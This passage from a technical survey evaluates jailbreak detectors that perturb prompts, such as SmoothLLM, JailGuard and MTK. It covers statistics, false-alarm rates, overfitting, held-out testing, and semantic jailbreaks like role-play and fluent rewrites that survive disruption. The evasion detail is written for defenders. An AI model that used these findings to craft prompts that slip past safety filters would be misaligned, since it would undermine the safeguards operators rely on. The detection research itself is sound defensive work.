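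A defender also doesn't know α for an incoming prompt, so they can't apply the guarantee to a new attack in advance. Lin and colleagues connect α to the disruption strength q by assuming that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, calling L a Lipschitz constant. Their argument needs this minimum for α(q), but a Lipschitz constant normally limits how quickly a quantity can change, which gives a maximum. The minimum is therefore a separate assumption, and it can fail when heavy disruptions garble the prompt, as they sometimes did in SmoothLLM's tests.

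Very few copies can be enough against fragile attacks, as Robey and colleagues found when they ran SmoothLLM with two copies against GCG. Lin and colleagues tested disrupt-and-rectify smoothing on Llama 2 with 5% of the prompt changed. GCG's success rate fell from 49.4% to 0–0.8% with ten copies and to 0.5–1.0% with two. Two copies took 1.6 seconds, about a fifth as long as ten.

Part of the reason may be how the vote treats ties. With two copies, a tie counts as a refusal, so the "majority" vote is the same as the single-refusal rule. That helps against attacks but removes the vote's protection against stray refusals. A defender who switches from ten copies to two should measure the false-alarm rate again.

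### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Testing a fixed number of copies wastes computation when the first few results are clear. But running an ordinary statistical test after every copy, and stopping when the result looks convincing, makes a false alarm more likely because each test is another chance for one. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that the false-rejection rate of this procedure approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

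Sequential tests account for the repeated checking. The best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, dates from the 1940s, and *ConSol* (2025) applies it to repeated answers from language models. In a jailbreak detector, the test would track how many times more likely the results so far are with a jailbreak than with a harmless prompt.

Suppose each copy of a harmless prompt has a 5% chance of being refused, and each copy of a jailbreak has a 50% chance.

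1. Start the ratio at 1.
2. After a refusal, multiply it by 0.50/0.05 = 10.
3. After an acceptance, multiply it by 0.50/0.95 = 0.53.
4. Flag the prompt if the ratio reaches 95, and pass it if the ratio falls to 0.05. These limits keep false alarms to about 1% and missed jailbreaks to about 5%.

The detector flags the prompt after two refusals in a row, which take the ratio to 100, and passes it after five acceptances in a row, which take the ratio to 0.04. About 77% of harmless prompts would pass after five copies. The single-refusal rule would flag the other 23%.

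The test works less well on jailbreaks that rarely draw a refusal. If the model refuses only 5% of a jailbreak's copies, the test in this example cannot distinguish it from a harmless prompt. Assuming a lower refusal rate for jailbreaks would catch more of them, but each prompt would need more copies.

The test also assumes that every copy has the same independent chance of drawing a refusal. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test that controls false alarms without assuming independence. It monitors a deployed system for a rise in safety failures, but a detector could apply the same calculation to the tries on a single prompt. The test only requires that a harmless prompt's chance of being refused stay at or below some limit p₀ on every try, regardless of earlier results.

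This test compares p₀ with a range of higher refusal rates, calculates a likelihood ratio for each, and averages the ratios. It raises an alarm when the average reaches one divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate. With p₀ = 1%, an acceptable rate of 1% and up to 50 tries, the average has to reach 100. A refusal on the first try gives only 50.5, but refusals on the first two tries give more than 3,000. The test has no rule for passing a prompt early, so a harmless prompt would use all 50 tries unless the defender added one.

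Research on reasoning questions gives a rough idea of how many model calls early stopping could save. Models often answer such questions several times and return the most common answer. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) stops once one answer has enough support, which cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 percentage points. *CITE* (2026) adds an error guarantee that holds no matter when sampling stops.

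Two other papers suggest ways to get more information from each model call. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) needs fewer samples because it uses prior information about how varied the answers are likely to be. A jailbreak detector could use earlier results from harmless prompts and known attacks in the same way. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities of the possible answers instead of only the answer the model gave. A detector with access to those probabilities could measure whether a refusal had become more likely, even if the model still complied.

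These methods repeat the same prompt, while a disruption detector changes the prompt each time. They may therefore save less computation in jailbreak detection, especially when only a few of the disruptions work.

### Base rates and small samples

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a test can still produce more false alarms than a service can handle. The table applies four pairs of rates to a million prompts, of which 1,000 are successful jailbreaks. The first row uses rounded rates from JailGuard's tuned mixture, and the other rows use invented rates.

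| Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Alarms that are jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 14 | 860 | 139,860 | 0.6 |
| 95 | 11 | 950 | 109,890 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 2 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 900 | 500 | 64 |

In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 81% of the prompts that JailGuard flagged were attacks. Attacks are probably much rarer on most services than in this mix of prompts, which the researchers described as a simulation of real traffic. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be false.

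The second and third rows could represent budgets of 300 and 50 tries. The larger budget catches 50 more jailbreaks and flags about 90,000 more harmless prompts. That would be hard to justify if every flagged prompt were refused, but it might be reasonable if flagged prompts went to a second automatic check.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. In the tests of noise search, Vicuna and Qwen 2.5 had false-alarm rates of zero on IFEval's 541 prompts. If the detector really raised no alarms, the true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.55% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), or about 5,500 false alarms in a million harmless prompts.

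Lin and colleagues also round their rates to two decimal places, so a reported zero could represent up to two alarms. With two alarms, the upper limit would be about 1.2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, an evaluator would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no alarms. Those prompts would also have to resemble the service's real traffic.

### Detectors that need only one run

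Some detectors avoid repeated tries by measuring how widely the model's token probabilities are spread at the start of its answer. Candogan and colleagues found that the probabilities for the first token were usually spread over more candidates after an attack than after a harmless prompt.

The SPD detector takes the logarithms of the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the answer. It passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. The table compares SPD with two disruption methods. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval and QNLI, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

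| Model and detector | Seconds | GCG caught (%) | AutoDAN caught (%) | False alarms, AlpacaEval (%) | False alarms, QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, SmoothLLM | 19.7 | 99.8 | 92.7 | 57.8 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, RA-LLM | 4.1 | 99.3 | 100 | 23.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 2, SPD | 0.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 23.1 | 99.7 | 32.3 | 12.5 | 46.1 |
| Vicuna, RA-LLM | 4.4 | 98.7 | 64.8 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
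| Vicuna, SPD | 0.4 | 99.0 | 95.8 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

SPD was much faster and usually more accurate. But on Vicuna it flagged about one in eight harmless prompts, which is too many for a filter that refuses whatever it flags, and it caught only 79% of PAIR's jailbreaks. Its training data included the same attack methods as the test, while SmoothLLM and RA-LLM required no training.

SPD can also work with hosted models that return only their five most likely tokens. Under this limit, it caught 85% of attacks on GPT-4 and wrongly flagged 9.5% of harmless prompts. The detection rate is imprecise because the test included only 40 attacks.

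Chen and colleagues' detector, FJD, uses only the probability of the most likely first token in the model's answer and flags the prompt if that probability is low. It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt to widen the gap in this probability between harmless prompts and jailbreaks. The model's answer can go straight to the user, so FJD needs no second run. Detection raised the running time of the test from 394 to 396 seconds.

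FJD also divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This can change which of two prompts has the more probable top token. In the paper's example, three possible tokens score 10, 9 and 1 for the first prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for the second. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The second prompt's probability falls further because both of its other tokens score fairly close to the top one, while only one does for the first prompt.

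Chen and colleagues report FJD's results as AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On AutoDAN's jailbreaks, FJD scored 0.96 with Llama 2 7B and 0.80 with Vicuna 7B, while SmoothLLM scored 0.82 and 0.78. At an AUC of 0.80, the ratings of jailbreaks and harmless prompts overlap considerably, so a threshold strict enough to avoid most false alarms would miss many jailbreaks.

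### Screening first and searching second

A fast detector can pass doubtful prompts to a slower, more accurate one, so a false alarm at the first stage uses extra computing but doesn't immediately deny the user an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It looks for requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it uses no disruptions. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

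If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about one fortieth as much computing as a single large classifier that checked every exchange.

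These figures are a demanding standard for disruption search. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of the classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use. Noise search with a budget of 50 adds about 50 calls for nearly every prompt, though the calls can be short.

A similar first stage would greatly reduce the computation spent on searching. If a screen sent 5.5% of prompts to a search with a budget of 50 tries, the average would fall from about 50 tries per prompt to 2.75. SPD's threshold on Vicuna would send about 12% of harmless prompts to the search, for an average of roughly six tries.

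The effect on false alarms is harder to predict. If the search flags 2% of harmless prompts regardless of the screen's result, the combined rate is 5.5% × 2% = 0.11%. But both stages may flag the same harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In the worst case, the screen would send the search every harmless prompt that the search would flag, and the combined rate would remain 2%.

Screening also limits detection, because jailbreaks that the first stage misses never reach the search. If the screen sends 95% of jailbreaks to the search and the search catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of an earlier two-stage version low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. A defender using noise search could do the same. With a budget of 50 tries, each additional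 percentage point of traffic sent to the search would add an average of half a try per prompt.

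## Testing on attacks the detector was not tuned on

A detector is overfit when its settings work better on the prompts used to choose them than on new prompts. The search may have picked a setting that did well on those prompts by chance, which testing on new prompts from the same attacks will reveal. The setting may also rely on something that the collected attacks share and other attacks lack, which only testing on different attacks will reveal.

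### How choosing the best setting inflates its score

Suppose a defender compares 100 settings, tests each on 200 prompts, and every setting has a true accuracy of 85%. The standard error of one measured accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The best of 100 independent results is, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true value. That setting would appear about 91% accurate, but its expected accuracy on new prompts would still be 85%.

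The next table gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of settings and prompts.

| Settings compared | 200 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each | 7,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The inflation is usually smaller in a real search. The settings are often similar and are tested on the same prompts, so their scores are correlated. Part of the winner's lead is also real, because some settings are better than others.

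Luck is probably a minor problem for JailGuard's text mixture, because the development set contained 7,000 prompts. Even picking the best of 1,000 independent mixtures would inflate the winner's accuracy by only 1.4 points on that set, or about one point on the full collection. Luck could therefore explain much of the mixture's 1.4-point lead over the best single disruption, but not easily its 3.8-point lead over a random choice from all eight disruptions.

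Collecting more prompts doesn't prevent the other kind of overfitting. Targeted insertion makes up about half of JailGuard's mixture and works best on long, repetitive prompts. It would be less effective against a short jailbreak with no repetition, however many long templates the defender had collected. This bias toward long prompts could also cause false alarms. JailGuard changes a fixed share of characters, so a long harmless document receives more changes than a short question. If most of the harmless prompts used in the search are short, the search could select disruptions that spoil long ones.

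### What to hold out

An evaluator can keep several things out of tuning, and each answers a different question.

| Kept out of tuning | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Individual prompts | Whether the settings were lucky on particular prompts |
| Attack families | Whether the detector catches a method of attack that was absent from tuning |
| Datasets | Whether the settings depend on the format or topics of one collection |
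| Models | Whether the settings work on another model |
| Later periods | Whether the detector still works after attacks and ordinary use have changed |

A role-play template filled with 50 harmful requests gives 50 nearly identical prompts, and a random split would put some of them in the tuning set and others in the test set. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, avoids this by keeping each example in the same set as all its paraphrases and disguised versions. Jailbreak tests should also keep together all the attacks built from one harmful request, because Kaška found that the source of a request can matter more than the attack technique.

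How hard a held-out attack family is to detect depends on how similar it is to the attacks in the tuning set. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to refine fluent prompts, so TAP is an easier test for a detector tuned on PAIR than for one tuned only on garbled suffixes.

### What the search studies held out

Zhang and colleagues chose JailGuard's mixture and threshold using a random 70% of their collection, then reported their main results on the whole collection. Those results therefore include the prompts used for tuning, and the other 30% came from the same attacks. The mixture's accuracy exceeded 70% on ten of the twelve text attacks but not on the other two, so it was uneven even on attacks available for tuning.

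The comparison is fairer than it may sound. The researchers also tuned SmoothLLM, the main rival, by running it with four to eight copies and reporting the result for whichever number gave the highest accuracy. JailGuard's search also had only a few settings to choose, which left little room to overfit.

For noise search, Lin and colleagues found the anchors using six prompts from each of five attacks, then tested the detector on the same five attacks. They don't say whether they removed those 30 prompts from the test. The overlap alone would probably change the results only slightly. If six of Qwen 2.5's roughly 60 AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks were used to find the anchors, and the detector caught all six, it would have caught 25 of the other 54, or 46% instead of 52%.

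The lack of a held-out attack matters more. The researchers also used jailbreaks from all five attacks to decide which tokens to disturb and what range of noise to search. But the second stage of the search doesn't use the anchors, so the detector can still use that stage if a new attack makes the anchors useless. AutoDAN-Turbo had the lowest detection rates even though it supplied a fifth of the anchor prompts, so including an attack in the tuning set doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch it.

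A better test of the anchors would take little extra compute, because the compute-heavy brute-force runs already exist for all 30 prompts. The researchers could leave out the six prompts from one attack, recount the most common tokens among the remaining disruptions, and run the detector on the attack they left out. If the same few tokens were the most common whichever attack was left out, the anchors would probably be a property of the model rather than of the attacks.

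Kaška tested the evolved rule on 22 attacks, but the short paper doesn't identify the attacks used to evolve it or say whether the final test included new ones. The evidence on new models is better, because the rule also worked on models other than the one used to train it.

Semantic smoothing, which trains a policy to choose a suitable rewriting for each prompt, was tested on one attack left out of training, AutoDAN. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with the trained policy than with random rewriting. For PAIR, which was used in training, the difference was 24 points. Most of the benefit of training therefore carried over to AutoDAN, but this is only one attack, and summarising every prompt worked almost as well against it.

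Nobody has measured how well the tuned settings for JailGuard and noise search work on a new attack family, so we don't know whether they would fail.

### Indirect evidence from trained classifiers

Researchers have run stricter tests on other kinds of detector, mainly classifiers that learn to recognise attacks from their text or from the model's internal activity. These results are only indirect evidence about disruption, because a classifier has far more opportunity to memorise its examples. It may have thousands or millions of parameters, while JailGuard's search adjusted only a handful.

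The most encouraging result comes from Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise jailbreaks, leaving out one type at a time and testing on it. The classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when trained on all types. When trained without the type it was tested on, it caught 96% to 100% of four types and 92% of the fifth, ethical appeals, which give the target model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

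The test was easier than the phrase "novel jailbreaks" suggests. Three of the five types belonged to one larger group, in which the prompt tells the model that it has special powers or permissions, so when one of these types was held out, similar jailbreaks stayed in the training set. Hawkins and colleagues labeled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some jailbreaks of the held-out type probably remained in the training data. Ethical appeals were the most distinctive type and had the lowest detection rate, which suggests that detection rates fall as attacks become less like the training examples.

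Leaving out whole datasets produced a much larger drop. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, with about 105,000 prompts. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test sets both included prompts from every dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

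The next table compares the probe's accuracy on new prompts from datasets used to train it with its accuracy on datasets left out of training. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Familiar dataset (%) | Held-out dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |
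| Safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The Enron dataset consists of harmless emails, so the detector's accuracy on it is one minus the false-alarm rate. That rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the emails were left out of training. Evaluators should therefore hold out harmless datasets as well as attacks.

Fomin attributes part of the drop to how the benchmark combines its sources. Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. Seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, changed accuracy on held-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points.

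Tests of disruption also tend to take attacks and harmless prompts from different sources. The model's refusal is a more meaningful signal than the format of an email, so the effect could be smaller. But a search might still favour disruptions that separate long prompts from short ones, or one request style from another.

PIDS-Bench found a similar problem with false alarms. Shire and Kim trained three classifiers and tested them on harmless prompts about security and related subjects. One classifier had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct), yet it flagged about a third of the harmless security prompts from public collections. Adding harmless prompts that resembled attacks to its training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but most of the false alarms on the public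 prompts remained.

A defender who tunes disruptions could make the same mistake by writing a few dozen harmless questions about sensitive subjects and adding them to the search. The settings may then work well on those questions but poorly on the ones users ask, so at least one set of harmless test prompts should come from a source the defender didn't use for tuning.

### Attacks that get missed with confidence

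Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three published prompt-injection detectors on different kinds of attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it fixed while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks a less than 1% probability of being attacks, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

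If a system screens prompts with a fast classifier before searching for a disruption, the defender should test the two stages together on a held-out attack. The defender should also sometimes send the search a random sample of prompts that the classifier scored low.

Noise search can also miss an attack without any sign that the result is uncertain. If none of its 50 tries produces a refusal, a jailbreak gets the same result as a harmless prompt.

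### Detectors that need no jailbreak examples

One way to avoid overfitting to known attacks is not to tune on jailbreaks at all. SmoothLLM can use random character changes at a fixed strength, and Gradient Cuff sets its threshold using only harmless prompts. Both rely on refusals the model learned in safety training, which may cover more than any set of attacks a defender could collect.

This approach prevents overfitting to a set of jailbreaks, but it doesn't ensure that every new attack is fragile. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM's character insertions detected 90% of attacks from GPTFuzz, a method that mutates hand-written templates, but only 56% of attacks that change the model's sampling settings. The researchers hadn't tuned the insertions on either attack, so tuning can't explain the difference.

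Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) is a stronger argument for avoiding jailbreak examples. Without disturbing the prompt, it compares the model's internal activity at each layer with stored examples of harmless and plainly harmful requests, and flags patterns unusual for harmless prompts. In the standard version, the harmful examples are ordinary requests from safety datasets, not products of the attacks used to test it. Its developers reported catching 95% of prompts from a version of GCG on Llama 2.

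*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) roughly reproduced this result, catching 92.9%. It then tested MTK on twelve groups of jailbreaks and on real messages from chatbot users. In the table, the first row for each model uses a threshold set on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions written for training models. The other rows use thresholds set on real messages.

| Model | Threshold set on | Intended false-alarm rate (%) | Actual rate on real messages (%) | Average detection rate (%) |
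|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 5 | 23.6 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 | Real messages | 5 | 5.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama 2 | Real messages | 1 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 5 | 11.6 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3 | Real messages | 5 | 3.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 | Real messages | 1 | 0.6 | 17.4 |

MTK transferred to attacks absent from its examples, but its high detection rates came with far more false alarms than intended because its threshold was too low for the messages people really send. Noise search may have a similar problem, since its reported false-alarm rates also come from curated instructions.

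Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. At the 5% threshold, MTK on Llama 3 caught 95.6% of AutoDAN's prompts but only 0.2% of those from SAA, a template with a machine-chosen suffix. Despite this low detection rate, MTK's AUC for SAA was 0.918. An AUC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be useful, so it can't replace the detection rate at the threshold the defender will use.

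Small changes to that threshold can greatly change how many attacks the detector catches. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The SAA prompts had nearly identical scores, so they crossed the threshold almost together. A test that reports a single threshold could make the detector look either useless or perfect against this attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues also found a possible case of selection bias. MTK's random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, affects which stored examples it uses. Among 50 runs, the seeds in the published version gave the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2. Randomly chosen seeds would be very unlikely to do this well, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose them. On Mistral, another open model, the detection rate for SAA ranged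 from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Noise search and JailGuard also make random choices, so evaluators should test them with several seeds and report the range of results.

### A worked test

The following test works for any detector whose input disruptions are chosen by search. It assumes five attack families with 100 successful jailbreaks each, and harmless prompts from several sources.

1. Remove near-duplicates, and give each harmful request to either tuning or testing, whichever attacks use it.
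2. Divide the harmless prompts into one set for the search, another for choosing the threshold and budget, and a third for the final test. The last two should resemble the service's real traffic, and at least one source should appear only in the final test.
3. Set one attack family aside. Use the other four to choose the disruptions, their strengths and any anchors.
4. Choose the threshold and search budget that keep false alarms below the chosen limit, still without using the held-out family. Then freeze every setting.
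5. Run the detector on the held-out family and the final harmless prompts, using several random seeds.
6. Run untuned random disruptions on the same prompts, with the same number of model runs and the same false-alarm limit.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with each of the other families held out.
8. Tune once more with all five families, and test that version on new prompts from each.

The last step is necessary because a low detection rate may be due to overfitting or to a held-out attack that is hard to detect even when it is in the tuning set. The table shows invented detection rates, all at the same false-alarm limit.

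| Attack family | Included in tuning (%) | Held out (%) | Untuned random disruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffixes | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Demonstrations of compliance | 96 | 88 | 75 |
| Fluent rewrites | 90 | 84 | 70 |
| Role-play templates | 88 | 52 | 60 |
| Mixed strategies | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Average | 86 | 75 | 68 |

On average, tuning helps even against held-out attacks, with a detection rate of 75% compared with 68% for random disruptions. But when role-play templates are left out of tuning, their detection rate falls by 36 percentage points, and the tuned detector does worse on them than the untuned one. The detector misses many of the mixed strategies in every column, mainly because they are hard to disrupt.

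The main figure reported for this detector should be its worst held-out result, 52%, alongside the rate for each attack family. A new attack could resemble any of these families or none of them, and an attacker who can choose will prefer the kind of attack the detector handles worst.

With only 100 jailbreaks per family, the true rate behind a measured 52% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and the eight-point difference from random disruptions could be due to chance. The lowest of several measured rates also tends to be below that family's true rate. If all five families had a true detection rate of 80%, the lowest measured rate would average about 75%. A defender can check the lowest rate by collecting more jailbreaks from that family and measuring again.

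An attack family with very few working jailbreaks is too small for this kind of test. JailGuard's collection has two for DeepInception, so the detection rate on that family can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The repeated searches need not take five times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues already have stored answers for each disruption, so they could leave out one attack and repeat JailGuard's search without running the model again. Keeping the final test untouched is harder. If the defender sees the 52%, adds a disruption aimed at role-play and runs the same test again, role-play is no longer a held-out attack. Attacks collected after the settings are frozen would provide a new test.

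### What to search again after a change

When a new attack appears, the defender should first run the existing detector on it. If detection is good enough, changing the settings only risks making something else worse. If it isn't, the defender can add the new attack to the tuning set, and the computation this takes depends on the method. JailGuard would need 64 new answers for each added jailbreak, eight for each of its eight text disruptions. Adding six prompts to the search for anchors would take about six hours on one graphics card.

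The defender then has to test every older attack again. Tehabsim and colleagues showed why by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA. They reset the threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate each time and tested on different SAA prompts.

| Model | SAA caught before (%) | SAA caught after (%) | Other attacks caught before (%) | Other attacks caught after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
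| Llama 2 | 4.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 100 | 56.3 | 49.2 |

The update worked very well against SAA on Llama 3 and Vicuna, but modestly reduced detection of the other attacks. On Mistral, it made detection of SAA worse and ruined detection of the rest. On Llama 2, replacing the SAA examples with ordinary harmful requests lowered detection of the other attacks just as much, so the SAA examples didn't cause the drop.

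MTK uses its examples differently from a disruption search, but a search faces a similar trade-off, because a mixture that gives more weight to a disruption for the new attack must give less to the others. To limit the loss, the defender can reject any new setting that lowers the detection rate on an older attack family by more than a fixed amount.

For a new model, finding new anchors for noise search takes about 30 hours, unless the model is closely related to the old one. Repeating JailGuard's text search requires about 450,000 new answers. The defender also needs to check the collection of attacks, because some old jailbreaks will no longer work. AlcaTRAz may need the least work, given Kaška's evidence that its rule transfers, but the defender should still test it on the new model.

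Even retraining the same classifier can change its best threshold. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A system that screens prompts with a classifier therefore needs a new threshold each time the classifier changes.

Changes in ordinary use require a smaller update. If people start sending longer documents or asking more questions about security, the defender can keep the same disruptions and reset the threshold and budget using recent harmless prompts. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, thresholds transferred better between two collections of real messages than from curated instructions to real messages, although neither transfer was exact.

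A defender can estimate how often to update the detector by tuning it on attacks collected up to a set date and testing it on those from each later month. Biswas cites research in which deployed filters missed a growing share of attacks over several months. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) proposes a much faster cycle, in which the defence updates itself while an attacker is still rewriting a prompt in response to the model's answers. Automatic updates would need automatic checks, since each change could alter the false-alarm rate or weaken detection of an older attack.

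## Jailbreaks that survive disruption, and attackers who know the detector

Retuning a detector helps against a new attack only if some disruption can break that attack. Some jailbreaks may survive disruption because they depend on the prompt's meaning, which small changes leave intact. Others come from attackers who know about the detector and keep revising a prompt until it passes.

### Why meaning may protect a jailbreak

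Semantic jailbreaks seem hard to expose by disrupting the input. A jailbreak written as a story may still work after paraphrasing, but a change strong enough to destroy its meaning would also ruin a harmless story, so the detector could no longer distinguish the two.

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak semantic if it is as fluent as ordinary writing and contains no short passage whose removal would stop it. SmoothLLM's published guarantee assumes nearly the opposite, that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found no such point even for GCG. For random swaps in GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

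attack success after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

On this curve, attack success falls to about 4% after six character changes and never drops below 1.3%. The paper therefore proposes a weaker assumption, that after k or more changes the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε. In its example, k is 6, ε is 5%, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt. About ten of those changes fall in the 100-character suffix, which is enough for a useful guarantee. PAIR's fluent prompts need a higher k, and changing 24 characters would give no guarantee against a jailbreak that keeps working until 30 have changed.

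Some jailbreaks survive disruption because the model doesn't treat the request as harmful. Zhang and colleagues examined attacks that no disruption in JailGuard's mixture could expose, and found that most involved only mildly harmful requests. In one, a novelist asked how a character might take valuables across a border unnoticed. A disruption can restore a refusal only if the model would refuse the underlying request, so a longer search for disruptions wouldn't help with these attacks.

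A weak point in the dilemma is the assumption that refusal depends only on what a prompt means. Wording matters too, as o3's uneven answers about a pyrotechnic compound showed. A disruption could therefore restore a refusal, or remove one that was already there, without changing the prompt's meaning.

### An audit of six defences

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published the most direct test of disruption on semantic jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources. The prompts included role-play, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrased requests. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

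Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes and what the data should look like if semantic jailbreaks violate that assumption. They predicted that SmoothLLM's vote would do no better than the undefended model, however many copies it used. They also expected that deleting more of the prompt would make no difference to Erase-and-Check, and that a perplexity filter would almost never flag a prompt. Under semantic smoothing, they expected the rewritten copies of a prompt to nearly all work or nearly all fail.

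The table gives attack success rates for the five defences tested on single prompts. Self-denoised smoothing used seven copies of each prompt, with 30% of the words masked for the model to fill in.

| Defence | Phi-4 (%) | Granite 4.1 (%) | Highest of the other four models (%) | Mean of all six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 4 | 15.17 |
| Semantic smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 1.5 | 16.00 |
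| Self-denoised smoothing | 36 | 28 | 0 | 10.66 |
| Erase-and-Check | 20 | 43 | 11 | 13.16 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 5 | 11.53 |

Most of the predictions held. Erase-and-Check gave the same average whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the perplexity detector flagged nothing at any of the five thresholds tested. The votes under semantic smoothing also split as expected. If most successful jailbreaks had succeeded in nearly all of their rewritten copies, switching from a majority vote to the single-refusal rule would have caught few more.

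The means understate how often attacks succeeded on the more vulnerable models, because four of the models refused every prompt without any defence. On Phi-4 and Granite, the average success rate was 40% with no defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 47% with semantic smoothing and 32% with self-denoised smoothing. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single prompts, choosing a well-aligned model protects better than adding any of these defences to a weak one.

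One result fits the researchers' argument less well. Self-denoised smoothing halved attack success on Granite, from 56% to 28%, the largest change in the table and very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The researchers treat this as noise rather than protection because the same defence raised the rate on Phi-4 by 12 points, but that rise was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). They also suggest that masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help Granite refuse. If so, a fairly crude disruption broke many semantic jailbreaks on at least one model.

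They object to the method mainly because a model asked to fill the gaps in a role-play will tend to restore it. The same could happen in disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published three months earlier and which the audit didn't include.

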